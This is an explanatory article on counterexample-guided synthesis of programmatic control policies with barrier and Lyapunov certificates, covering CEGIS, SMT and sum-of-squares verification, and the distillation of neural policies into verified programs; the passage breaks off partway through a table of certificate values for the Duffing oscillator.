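# Counterexample-guided synthesis of programmatic policies with Lyapunov or barrier certificates

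## What has to be proved about a control policy?

A control policy is a rule that maps the state of a system to an action. For example, a policy might map a car's position and speed to a brake setting. Counterexample-guided synthesis of programmatic policies is a family of methods that search for such a rule in the form of a short program, together with a certificate, a mathematical function that proves a property of the system's behavior under the rule. A learner proposes a candidate, a verifier checks it, and the learner uses any failures the verifier finds to guide its next proposal.

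These methods draw on two older kinds of proof. Control engineers prove that a machine settles by finding an energy-like quantity that always falls. Computer scientists prove in much the same way that a program loop terminates, or that some property still holds after every pass through it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) treats both as instances of a proof rule: if a function with certain properties exists, then the system behaves as required.

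### The closed-loop system

A common test case is the inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller has to keep balanced on its lower end. Its state s is the angle from upright and the angular velocity, and the action a is the push that the controller applies. A model of the system gives the rate at which the state changes, ds/dt = f(s, a). Once a policy π chooses the action, a = π(s), the starting state alone determines all future states. The dynamics and the policy together form the closed-loop system, whose state changes at the rate g(s) = f(s, π(s)).

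Digital controllers act at intervals, so many authors work in discrete time. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill et al., 2019) holds each action constant for a short time t and approximates the next state as F(s) = s + g(s)·t. A trajectory is then the infinite sequence s, F(s), F(F(s)), ... instead of the curve it would be in continuous time.

A policy is safe if no trajectory from the initial set reaches the unsafe set. The initial set contains every state in which the system may start, and the unsafe set contains every state it must never enter. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues let the angle start anywhere between −20 and 20 degrees and the angular velocity anywhere between −20 and 20 degrees per second, and they count a state as unsafe when either number reaches 90. Stability is a separate requirement that trajectories converge to a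 target state, which for the pendulum is upright and at rest.

### What simulation leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The policy acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the average reward. The resulting policy tends to work, but training does not prove that it always will, because the training runs are finite in number and length, and reading the weights does not reveal how they relate to the task.

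Testing a trained policy can easily miss rare failures. Zhu and colleagues ran each of their trained networks 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds each. On a pendulum that must stay within 23 degrees of upright, the network failed 60 times. On seven of their fifteen benchmark systems it never failed, which is encouraging, but the tests covered less than 14 hours of operation per system, from 1,000 starting points out of infinitely many. When they lengthened the pole in a cart-and-pole task after training, the network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of seeing no failure.

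A proof has to cover every initial state and unlimited time, but it applies only to the model, which may be inaccurate. Zhu and colleagues replace the non-polynomial terms in the pendulum's equations with polynomial approximations, and they warn that their formula for the next state can be inaccurate when f is strongly nonlinear. They can allow for some error by adding a bounded disturbance to f and proving safety for every value the disturbance might take. The proof does not cover a real pendulum whose deviation from the model exceeds those bounds.

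### Policies as short programs

A programmatic policy is a policy in the form of a short program. The language of Zhu and colleagues needs only three rules, in which a vertical bar means "or":

```
E  ::=  constant | variable | E + E | E × E
C  ::=  E ≤ 0
P  ::=  return E  |  if C then return E else P
```

An expression E is a polynomial in the state variables, and a condition C holds when a given polynomial is at most 0. A program P either returns the value of an expression as its action or tests a condition. If the condition holds, the program returns the value of an expression, and otherwise it runs another program. The simplest policies have no branches. One that the researchers found for the pendulum returns −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity, which pushes the rod back harder the further it leans and the faster it falls.

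Their program for the Duffing oscillator, roughly a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, does need branches. The state is a position x and a velocity y, with dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −0.6y − x − x³ + a. The system starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and both must stay between −5 and 5.

```
if E₁(x, y) ≤ 0:         return 0.39x − 1.41y
else if E₂(x, y) ≤ 0:    return 0.88x − 2.34y
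else:                    abort
```

E₁ and E₂ are polynomials of degree four; the first begins 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y and ends in −680. The abort line is a guard outside the grammar, and the proof must show, among other things, that the program never reaches it.

### Safety: invariants and barrier certificates

Induction can prove a control policy safe without checking infinitely many endless trajectories one at a time. The proof requires an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and that the closed-loop system never leaves once inside. Every trajectory starts in this set and each step keeps it there, so no trajectory reaches an unsafe state.

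An inductive invariant is usually smaller than the set of states that satisfy the safety condition, because some of those states lead to a violation. For example, a pendulum leaning at 80 degrees and falling outwards at 80 degrees per second is still safe but is about to cross the limit. The oscillator program combines two regions into one invariant. Its first branch keeps the system inside the region where E₁ ≤ 0, and its second branch either keeps the system inside the region where E₂ ≤ 0 or moves it into the first region. Neither region contains all the initial states, but their union does, so the union is an inductive invariant and no run from an initial state reaches the abort line.

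A barrier certificate describes an invariant by means of a function. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced the method for safety verification, taking the term from earlier work on checking models against data. A function B of the state is a barrier certificate in discrete time if it meets three conditions:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
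2. B(s) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. B cannot become positive along a trajectory.

B is at most 0 at the start, and the third condition ensures that it stays at most 0 forever. B is above 0 in every unsafe state, so no trajectory reaches one.

From here on, the safe side is always B ≤ 0. Papers differ on this convention. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) and *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) use B ≥ 0 instead, which changes every inequality but doesn't affect the results.

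The third condition has two forms. The non-increasing form requires that B(F(s)) ≤ B(s) at every state. The threshold form requires only that B(F(s)) ≤ 0 wherever B(s) ≤ 0.

A toy system whose state s is a single number shows how the threshold and non-increasing forms differ. An action a moves the system to s + a. The system starts between −1 and 1, and every state at distance 2 or more from zero is unsafe. The policy a = −s/2 halves the state at each step. The function B(s) = s² − 1 is at most 0 on the initial states and at least 3 on the unsafe ones. Each step changes B by −3s²/4, which is never positive, so B satisfies both forms. The policy a = s³ − s makes the next state s³. This policy is also safe, because cubing a number between −1 and 1 leaves it in that range, and B satisfies the threshold form. But B fails the non-increasing form, because at s = 2 the next state is 8 and B rises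 from 3 to 63. This failure doesn't affect safety, since no run from the initial set visits s = 2.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Barrier Functions* that the non-increasing form is stricter than safety requires. It forces the system to respect every level of B, so a trajectory that starts with B at 17 can never exceed 17, even though safety depends only on the level 0. The form is still used for computational reasons. If two functions satisfy it along with the first two conditions, so does any weighted average of them. The set of valid certificates is therefore convex, which lets efficient optimization methods search it. The threshold form loses that property because the states at which B must pass the test depend on B itself.

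Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023) show in *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* that every safe discrete-time system has a non-increasing barrier certificate. Let B be 0 on the states that trajectories from the initial set can reach, and 1 everywhere else. A reachable state leads only to reachable states, so B never rises. But writing this function down requires knowing the reachable states, which is the original problem. In practice, people search among polynomials or other simple functions, and a safe policy may have no certificate of that form.

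In continuous time the first two conditions are unchanged, and the third concerns the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. By the chain rule this rate is ∇B(s)·g(s), the sum over all state variables of the slope of B in that variable times the variable's speed. The non-increasing form requires the rate to be at most 0 at every state. The threshold form requires it to be below 0 only at the states where B(s) = 0, because B changes continuously along a trajectory and would have to pass upwards through 0 to become positive. The discrete threshold form has to check the whole region B ≤ 0, because a single step could take B from negative to positive without passing through 0.

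The rate of change of B has to be strictly below 0 on the boundary, where B = 0. Prajna and Jadbabaie originally also allowed a rate of exactly 0 there, but Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems* that this version is unsound in degenerate cases. For example, suppose a single number s grows at the constant rate 1, and B(s) = s³. B is 0 only at s = 0, where its rate of change, 3s², is also 0, yet the trajectory still crosses from negative to positive B. The strict inequality rules this out. Another repair, which goes back to work by Nagumo in the 1940s, keeps the weak inequality but requires the gradient ∇B to be nonzero everywhere on the boundary.

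### Stability: Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, proves that the system approaches a target state s*, at which the policy holds it at rest. The conditions on such a function V are:

1. V(s*) = 0.
2. V(s) > 0 at every other state.
3. V falls at every state other than s*: V(F(s)) < V(s) in discrete time, ∇V(s)·g(s) < 0 in continuous time.

The Lyapunov function V falls along every trajectory but cannot go below 0, so it must approach a limit. That limit must be 0, because otherwise the state would stay away from the target s* and V would keep falling by at least some minimum amount. The state therefore tends to s*, the only place where V is 0. Both of these conclusions assume that the dynamics are continuous and that the trajectory stays in a bounded region where the conditions on V hold.

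That last assumption needs care, because verifiers often check the conditions only on a bounded domain. A trajectory might leave the domain while V is still decreasing and enter states where the conditions have not been checked. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) therefore also requires a level β such that the set of states with V(s) ≤ β lies inside the domain and contains every initial state. Because V cannot rise back above β, trajectories that start in this set stay in it and converge. The set of all states from which the system converges is called the region of attraction. Without such a level, a Lyapunov function shows only that some region of attraction exists, not how large it is.

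Neither safety nor convergence implies the other. In the toy system, the policy that does nothing (a = 0) is safe, with s² − 1 as its barrier certificate, but it doesn't drive the state to zero. Conversely, a pendulum can swing past its permitted angle before coming to rest. A Lyapunov function V can also prove safety if, for some c, the states with V(s) ≤ c include all the initial states and none of the unsafe ones. V − c is then a barrier certificate. For the halving policy, V(s) = s² is a Lyapunov function and s² − 1 is the resulting barrier certificate.

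### What the inequalities contain

Wang and colleagues describe the conditions on B and V as replacing a condition on trajectories with a pointwise condition on states. Each inequality involves one state and either its successor or its rate of change, with no time variable. The inequalities must still hold at infinitely many states, but they can now be checked algebraically by asking whether any state violates one. Solvers for formulas over real numbers can search for such a state, and convex optimization can sometimes prove that none exists.

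Wang and colleagues caution that calling something a "certificate" does not mean it can be checked quickly. Prajna and Jadbabaie note that deciding whether a polynomial in several variables is nonnegative everywhere is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

How hard the proof is depends a good deal on the policy, because the policy is part of F and g and therefore appears in the third condition. With a linear rule for the oscillator and a certificate of degree four, the discrete non-increasing form is a polynomial inequality in two variables, of degree at most twelve. With a neural policy, the same inequality contains the whole network. Most of the networks that Zhu and colleagues trained have two hidden layers, of 240 and 200 neurons, with more than 48,000 weights and a nonlinear function at every neuron. They reported in 2019 that the best neural-network verifiers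 then available were ineffective on such policies over unlimited time. They based their method on the conjecture that a proof would be easier to find for a short program.

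## How does a loop of guesses and counterexamples produce a provable policy?

A linear policy for the pendulum has two unknown constants, and a certificate of degree four in two variables has fifteen unknown coefficients. A program or formula with unknown constants like these is called a sketch. Filling it in means finding numbers for which the certificate's inequalities hold at every state:

*there exist parameters p such that, for all states s, the conditions Q(p, s) hold.*

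The problem is hard because "there exist" and "for all" both range over infinitely many values. It gets easier when one of them is held fixed. For fixed parameters, the question is whether any state violates Q. For a fixed, finite list of states, the question is whether any parameters satisfy a finite set of inequalities. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) alternates between these two questions:

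1. The learner chooses parameters that satisfy Q at every state on a finite list.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a state that violates Q under those parameters.
3. If there is no such state, the candidate is proved. Otherwise the violating state, the counterexample, joins the list and the loop returns to step 1.

If no parameters fit the list, none can fit all states, and the sketch has no solution.

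### Origin in program sketching

The loop comes from research on writing software automatically. In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, presented a language in which a programmer writes part of a program and leaves the rest to a synthesizer. The smallest example that Solar-Lezama gives in *Program sketching* (2012) amounts to two lines:

```
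y = x * ??
assert y == x + x
```

The synthesizer has to replace the hole, ??, with a constant that makes the assertion true for every input x, and it finds 2. In control problems, the holes are the constants of the policy and certificate, and the inputs are states. In 2008, *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, by Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, generalized the original algorithm to concurrent programs under the name CEGIS.

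Solar-Lezama traces the idea to counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique for checking systems with too many states to enumerate. It checks a simplified model of the system and, when the model fails in a way the real system cannot, refines the model to exclude that failure. In CEGIS, the finite list of inputs takes the place of the simplified model.

The method relies on the empirical hypothesis that, for most sketches, a few inputs covering the common case and the corner cases are enough to determine the solution. In a sketch of the AES cipher, the synthesizer found more than a thousand 32-bit constants after trying only 600 candidates. The hypothesis failed for a sketch that adds two four-bit numbers by looking up the answer in an empty table. Each input reveals only one table entry, so the synthesizer needed one round for every possible input.

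### A worked example

Suppose the state is a single number x, and an action u between −1 and 1 moves it to 1.2x + u. Without control, x grows by 20% at every step. The system starts with |x| at most 3, and a state is unsafe if |x| is 4 or more. The policy sketch is u = −kx, clipped to between −1 and 1. Written as a program, it has three branches and one unknown constant, k.

For brevity, the example uses a fixed certificate, B(x) = x² − 9. It is at most 0 on the initial states and at least 7 on the unsafe ones, so only the third barrier condition depends on k. In its threshold form, this condition requires that whenever |x| ≤ 3, the next state also lies between −3 and 3. No policy can satisfy the non-increasing form at every state, because B always rises beyond |x| = 5, where the state grows by more than the largest permitted action can cancel.

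The learner starts with k = 0.1. The verifier finds that at x = 3 the action is −0.3 and the next state is 3.6 − 0.3 = 3.3, where B is 1.89. This violates the condition, so x = 3 is a counterexample. The policy itself is unsafe, since the state then grows to 3.63, 3.993 and 4.39.

The learner now needs a k that works at x = 3. Without clipping, this means 3.6 − 3k ≤ 3, or k ≥ 0.2. (Clipping matters only when k is above 1/3, and then the next state is 2.6, which also passes.) Suppose the learner proposes k = 0.25. For |x| ≤ 3, the action is at most 0.75 in size, so it isn't clipped and the next state is 0.95x. This is at most 2.85 in size, so there is no counterexample. After two guesses and one counterexample, the loop has a proof that covers every initial state and unlimited time.

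The counterexample x = 3 by luck requires k ≥ 0.2, which is exactly the range of k for which the policy is safe. With k = 0.1, every state between about 2.73 and 3 violates the condition, so the verifier could have returned x = 2.8 instead. That counterexample would have required only k ≥ 0.129, and a second guess of 0.13 would have failed again at x = 3. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, therefore improve each counterexample before using it. A local optimizer moves the state in the direction that makes the violation worse, which here would take it from 2.8 to 3.

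The loop works the same way when the certificate has unknown coefficients. Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers*, search for a Lyapunov function whose coefficients form a matrix P. At a fixed state, the conditions are linear in the entries of P, so each counterexample adds two linear inequalities, one to keep the function positive and one to stop it rising. Standard optimization software solves such systems quickly, and the method handled models with up to ten state variables. Other learners search less regular spaces. *Fossil 2.0* (2023) trains neural networks as candidate certificates, and Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, evolve formulas for both the controller and the certificate.

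### SMT solvers: searching for a violation

Checking k = 0.25 by hand was easy because the next state is a simple multiple of x. For harder systems, many tools use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers can be satisfied and gives satisfying values if so. The verifier gives the solver the negation of the condition it wants to prove. For k = 0.1 the query is:

*Is there an x with x² − 9 ≤ 0 and (1.1x)² − 9 > 0?*

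If the solver finds such an x, it is a counterexample. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", the condition holds at every state.

Ahmed and colleagues use the solver Z3, which handles polynomial queries exactly. It avoids rounding error by representing an irrational number such as √2 as a root of a polynomial, together with two rational numbers that isolate that root. Exact methods are slow, however. Kong and colleagues note that the running time of a standard one, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, grows doubly exponentially, and that it cannot handle functions such as sine. A pendulum's equations contain a sine, and with sines the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every query correctly.

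Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, get around this by allowing a small error δ. They loosen each equation or inequality in the query by δ, so that x = 0, for example, becomes |x| ≤ δ. Their procedure then returns one of two answers:

- **Unsatisfiable:** the original query has no solution, so the certificate condition holds.
- **δ-satisfiable:** the loosened query has a solution. The original query may or may not have one.

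If every variable has a bounded range, an algorithm can always return one of these answers correctly, even when the query contains sines and exponentials.

Solvers such as dReal use branch-and-prune, which evaluates formulas on whole intervals instead of single points. For k = 0.25, the next value of B is 0.9025x² − 9. When x lies between −3 and 3, x² lies between 0 and 9, so the next value of B lies between −9 and −0.8775. Since this value is never positive, the solver can rule out counterexamples in the entire interval at once.

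For k = 0.1, the same calculation gives a range from −9 to 1.89, which is inconclusive, so the solver splits the interval in half. Between 0 and 3, x² must be greater than about 7.44 to satisfy the query, so the solver discards everything below about 2.73. It keeps discarding and splitting until nothing is left or it reaches an interval small enough to count as a solution within δ.

The borderline policy k = 0.2 shows why "δ-satisfiable" is inconclusive. Under this policy, the next state equals x, so B stays constant. The policy is safe, and the exact query, x² − 9 ≤ 0 and x² − 9 > 0, has no solution. But x = 3 satisfies the loosened query, so the solver may return it as a spurious counterexample, a reported failure caused by the approximation rather than the system.

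Gao and colleagues argue that such an answer is still informative, because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. The policy k = 0.2 illustrates this. If a modeling error added just 0.001 to the state at each step, the state could drift from 3 to 4 in 1,000 steps. The policy k = 0.25 has a larger safety margin, and the solver must return "unsatisfiable" for any δ below 0.4.

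Verdier and Mazo build this margin into the certificate by requiring their function to fall at a fixed positive rate or faster until the system reaches a goal region. If the function could fall arbitrarily slowly, the condition might hold by too small a margin for the solver to confirm.

### Sum-of-squares programming: searching for a proof

Sum-of-squares programming tries to prove an inequality directly. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative. Take p(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1. If z is the column of monomials (1, x, x²), then p equals zᵀQz for each of these matrices, whatever the number q:

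```
        1      0     −q
Q  =    0    2q−1     0
       −q      0      1
```

We can choose q because x² can arise either as x times x or as 1 times x². The goal is to make Q positive semidefinite, which means that vᵀQv is at least 0 for every vector v. Setting q = 0 fails because the middle entry is −1, but q = 1 works and gives the decomposition p(x) = (x² − 1)² + x².

Farina (2025), in *Polynomial optimization*, proves that a polynomial is a sum of squares if and only if such a positive semidefinite matrix exists. Finding one is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem that solvers handle efficiently. Software such as *SOSTOOLS* (Papachristodoulou, Prajna and colleagues, 2013) translates the polynomial problem into a semidefinite program and the answer back.

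The condition in the worked example has to hold only where |x| ≤ 3, so its proof uses the fact that 9 − x² is nonnegative there. For k = 0.25:

9 − 0.9025x² = 0.8775 + 0.9025 · (9 − x²)

The left side is −B at the next state. When |x| ≤ 3, both terms on the right are nonnegative, so B is at most 0 at the next state. Anyone can check the equation by multiplying it out. In larger problems, sums of squares replace the constants 0.8775 and 0.9025, and the solver has to find their coefficients.

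The solver can find the certificate's coefficients at the same time, as long as they appear linearly in the conditions. Zhu and colleagues use the non-increasing form, where the coefficients do appear linearly, so their learner proposes only the program. A successful verification then returns both the certificate and the proof.

When the search fails, however, the solver reports only that the problem is infeasible, without returning a violating state. For k = 0.1, no proof of this form can exist because 9 − 1.21x² is negative at x = 3, but the solver doesn't identify that point. Zhu and colleagues therefore define a counterexample instead as an initial state that no verified program covers yet.

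The search can also fail when the inequality is true. The Motzkin polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, is never negative but is not a sum of squares. Papachristodoulou and colleagues report that the sum-of-squares condition often gives the exact answer in practice, and allowing polynomials of higher degree in the proof can help. In one example, Farina looks for a lower bound on x over a region in the plane. Polynomials of degree two give no bound, degree four gives −0.914, and degree eight gives −0.473, the true minimum.

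Higher degrees and more variables make the matrix larger. The barrier condition for the Duffing oscillator has degree twelve in two variables and needs a matrix with 28 rows. A condition of the same degree in ten variables would need 8,008 rows.

Rounding is also a problem, because most semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic and their proofs hold only approximately. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) gives an example in which numerical error produced a false barrier certificate, and reports that the error grows with the size of the matrix and the degree of the polynomial. It rechecks the resulting inequalities with an exact algebraic method. *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) also relies on an exact check afterwards, and reports that infinite-precision solvers work only on small problems. *Computer-assisted proofs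 for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* (2020) instead solves a slightly perturbed problem and uses the perturbation to absorb the numerical error, which yields an exact decomposition.

### Reachability analysis: enclosing every trajectory

Reachability analysis can prove safety without a certificate. Starting from the initial set, it computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the closed-loop system could be in at each step. If none of these sets touches the unsafe set, the system is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers. The proof extends to unlimited time if one of the sets fits inside an earlier one, because the sets computed up to that point then form an inductive invariant.

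With k = 0.25, the interval from −3 to 3 shrinks to the interval from −2.85 to 2.85 after one step. The new interval fits inside the old one, which completes the proof.

For most nonlinear systems, the exact set is too complicated to compute, so the analysis uses a simpler set that encloses it. Suppose a tool bounds the two terms of the next state, 1.2x and −0.25x, separately. The first lies between −3.6 and 3.6 and the second between −0.75 and 0.75, so their sum lies between −4.35 and 4.35. This interval overlaps the unsafe set, even though no real trajectory goes beyond 2.85. The error arises because the calculation allows x to be 3 in one term and −3 in the other. It also accumulates, because the next step starts from this overly wide interval and ends with one that reaches about 6.2 in each direction.

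Splitting the initial set reduces the error. For x between 2.4 and 3, the same calculation puts the next state between 2.13 and 3.0, which is close to the true range of 2.28 to 2.85. Ten intervals of this width cover the initial set, and all ten lead back into it, so the proof succeeds. But ten intervals per variable would mean ten billion boxes for a system with ten state variables. More sophisticated tools track how the terms depend on one another, which gives tighter enclosures but takes more computation per step.

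When reachability analysis fails, it returns an enclosing set that overlaps the unsafe set. The set alone doesn't show whether the overlap contains a real trajectory, as it does for k = 0.1, or comes entirely from the approximation, as in the calculation that reached 4.35.

### Soundness and completeness

A synthesis loop is sound if every candidate it accepts is correct. Ahmed and colleagues point out that soundness depends only on the verifier. The learner can round its numbers or guess at random, because a bad candidate will not pass the check. An "unsatisfiable" answer from Z3 or dReal is sound, and so is a reachability proof if the software always rounds its sets outwards. A floating-point sum-of-squares result needs an exact check before it counts as a proof.

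A loop is complete if it finds a correct candidate whenever the sketch contains one. A sound loop can easily be incomplete, because the verifier may reject correct candidates, as dReal may with k = 0.2 and the coarse interval calculation does with k = 0.25. The loop then misses a valid policy, but it doesn't accept an unsafe one.

The learner may also never propose a correct candidate. Verdier and Mazo acknowledge that their evolutionary search may not find a solution within a fixed number of iterations, even if one exists. Kong and colleagues explain that CEGIS is complete when there are finitely many candidates, because it can try them all, but that this argument fails for real-valued parameters. With such parameters, whether the loop stops depends on how the learner chooses candidates.

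Their own algorithm keeps a whole range of parameter values instead of testing single candidates, and uses each counterexample to shrink the range. In the worked example, it might start with k between 0 and 1, and the counterexample x = 3 would reduce this to between 0.2 and 1. They prove that the algorithm always stops, either with a proof that no parameters work or with parameters that satisfy the conditions to within δ. This makes the search complete up to δ, but nearly satisfying the conditions doesn't prove safety, so a sound verifier still has to check the exact inequalities.

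## How is a neural policy replaced by a verified program?

A trained neural policy is hard to verify but easy to query for an action in any state. A synthesis procedure can therefore search a chosen family of short programs for one whose actions closely match the network's, and verify that program instead. The network serves as an oracle that supplies good actions to imitate, and the proof does not involve it.

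### Imitation first, verification afterwards

A program that copies the oracle only on the oracle's own trajectories can fail badly. Suppose a steering program learns from recordings of a network that drives well. If a small steering error takes the car towards a wall, the program has no examples of how to recover, because the network never drove there. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by simulating the current program, collecting states it reaches, and recording what the network would do in them. The next program must also match the network on those states.

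Verma and colleagues tested the method on a car-racing simulator. Their sketch allowed programs that switch between several PID controllers, a standard type that reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. One program they found sets the car's acceleration from just two of its 29 sensors. The programs drove worse than the network but could complete a lap. They then used off-the-shelf tools to check several properties of the finished programs.

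In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained decision trees, which are programs made of nested if-then-else tests. Their algorithm, VIPER, collects states by running the current tree. It then uses the oracle's estimates of future reward to give more weight in training to states where a wrong action would most reduce that reward. This weighting keeps the trees small. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER achieved a perfect score with a 769-node tree, while imitation without the weights needed 7,967 nodes.

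Bastani and colleagues needed a model of the game to prove that a tree never loses, so they wrote a simplified version of Pong. A tree with 31 nodes played it perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts close to one side, the tree keeps moving the paddle back and forth, and the ball can get past it. The researchers repaired the tree by hand, adding a test at the top that selects a safer action in the affected states. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The researchers left automatic repair as an open problem.

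Zhu and colleagues automated that step in 2019 by running the verifier during the search. When the verifier cannot prove a program safe for all initial states, the algorithm trains further programs for the remaining states until the proofs together cover every initial state.

### Searching among safe programs

Zhu and colleagues define the program they want as

*P\* = the program P that maximizes d(π, P), among all programs that fit the sketch and are provably safe,*

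where π is the neural oracle and d measures how closely P imitates it. Safety is a hard constraint, while closeness is only something to maximize.

The sketch for the pendulum is a single line with two unknown constants:

```
return θ₁·η + θ₂·ω
```

Here η is the angle and ω is the angular velocity. A rule this simple cannot reproduce everything a network with tens of thousands of weights does. Zhu and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because staying safe is often easier than performing well. They cite earlier experiments in which a robot could stand up with a linear policy but needed a neural policy to learn an efficient walking gait.

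The algorithm solves this optimization problem only approximately. It first looks for a program that imitates the oracle well, then tries to prove that program safe. The result is a safe program that resembles the oracle, but there may be another safe program that imitates the oracle more closely.

### Learning the constants by random search

To score a choice of constants θ, the algorithm runs the program in simulation and compares its actions with the oracle's. Each state s on a simulated trajectory contributes

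- −(P(s) − π(s))² if s is not an unsafe state,
- −MAX, a large fixed penalty, if s is unsafe.

The total score D(θ) is the sum over the trajectories. It would be 0 for a program that matched the oracle in every state it visited and never reached an unsafe state.

Ordinary gradient descent does not suit this score well. Changing θ changes which states the program visits, and the score jumps whenever a trajectory starts or stops touching the unsafe set. The algorithm therefore uses random search, which needs only the scores themselves. Starting from θ = 0, it repeatedly picks a random direction δ, tries a small step of size ν both ways, and updates

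*θ ← θ + α · [D(θ + νδ) − D(θ − νδ)] / ν · δ,*

where α is the learning rate. If the step along δ scored better, θ moves along δ. If the opposite step scored better, θ moves the other way. The bigger the difference, the further it moves.

The worked example from the previous section has one constant, k, in the policy u = −kx. Here the oracle's action at x = 2 is −1, and the score counts only that state to keep the arithmetic short, so D(k) = −(1 − 2k)². The search starts at k = 0 with δ = 1, ν = 0.1 and α = 0.05. The two trial values, 0.1 and −0.1, score −0.64 and −1.44. The difference is 0.8, so k moves by 0.05 · 0.8/0.1 = 0.4. If the next direction is δ = −1, the trial values 0.3 and 0.5 score −0.16 and 0, and k moves to 0.48, closer to 0.5, where the program's action matches the oracle's.

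This search produced the pendulum policy given earlier, −12.05η − 5.87ω. The penalty steers the search away from constants that cause failures in simulation, but it has no effect on failures that the sampled trajectories miss, so the program still needs a proof.

### Proving one linear policy safe

The verifier holds the policy's constants fixed and looks for a barrier certificate E, a polynomial in the state variables. The user chooses the maximum degree of E, which is four in the running examples. E must meet the three barrier conditions, with the third in its non-increasing form.

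Sum-of-squares programming turns each condition into an equation between polynomials. Take the Duffing oscillator, which starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. One way to prove that E is at most 0 on this box is to find sums of squares σ₀, σ₁ and σ₂ such that

*−E(x, y) = σ₀ + σ₁ · (6.25 − x²) + σ₂ · (4 − y²).*

Inside the box both brackets are nonnegative, so the right side is too, and E is at most 0. The unsafe set has four parts, one beyond each side of the larger box from −5 to 5. In the part where x > 5, for example, E is positive if it can be written as a small positive constant plus a sum of squares plus (x − 5) times another sum of squares.

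The third condition requires E(s) − E(F(s)) to be nonnegative, where F(s) is the next state under the policy. This needs to hold only inside the larger box, because E is positive everywhere outside it and the invariant therefore lies within it.

Because the policy is already fixed, a single semidefinite program can find E and the sums of squares together. If θ were also unknown, E(F(s)) would contain products of θ with the coefficients of E, and the problem would no longer be convex. This is a practical reason to learn the policy before searching for the certificate.

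Zhu and colleagues mention that a technical report extends the framework from safety to stability.

### Covering the initial states

One linear policy with one certificate may not cover every initial state. The outer loop therefore collects several. In simplified form:

```
 1  covered ← empty set;  branches ← empty list
 2  while covered does not contain every initial state:
 3      s₀ ← an initial state outside covered
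 4      r ← diameter of the initial set
 5      repeat:
 6          R ← initial states within r of s₀ in each variable
 7          P ← linear policy that imitates the oracle from R
 8          E ← barrier certificate for P with initial set R
 9          if the verifier found E:
10              add the region E ≤ 0 to covered
11              add (E, P) to branches;  go to line 2
12          else:  r ← r / 2
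13  return the program built from branches
```

Line 3 supplies the counterexample, an initial state that no proved invariant contains yet. An SMT solver can look for one by checking whether the initial box contains a state where every certificate found so far, each a polynomial, is above 0.

Line 4 sets r so large that R is the entire initial set on the first attempt. If one linear policy works everywhere, the algorithm finishes after one pass. Otherwise line 12 halves r and the algorithm trains and verifies again. The oscillator's initial box is 5 wide and 4 high, so its diameter is about 6.4. Halving r once around the state (2.249, 2) would leave the part of the box where x is at least −0.95 and y is at least −1.2.

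A smaller region makes it easier to find both a policy and a certificate. The policy has to imitate the oracle over a narrower range of behavior, which a straight line approximates better, and the certificate has to include fewer initial states. Even so, repeatedly halving the region is not guaranteed to succeed.

Line 10 adds the whole region E ≤ 0 to the covered set, not just R. This region must contain R but is often larger, so a proof that started from a small part of the initial set may cover much more of it.

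This loop adds a new branch to the program for each counterexample and leaves the existing branches unchanged, whereas the CEGIS loop of the previous section revises its candidate to fit each counterexample. The program grows until its branches cover all the initial states.

### The oscillator program

For the Duffing oscillator, the first policy that Zhu and colleagues obtained was P₁ = 0.39x − 1.41y, with the certificate

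*E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680.*

The verifier had proved P₁ safe from only part of the initial box. The search for an uncovered state returned x = 2.249, y = 2, where E₁ is about 1,129. Training around this state gave P₂ = 0.88x − 2.34y, with the certificate

*E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619.*

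At the counterexample, E₂ is about −164, so the new region contains it. The values at the corners of the initial box show how the two regions divide the work:

| Corner (x, y) | E₁ | E₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (−2.5, −2) | −1 | 213 |
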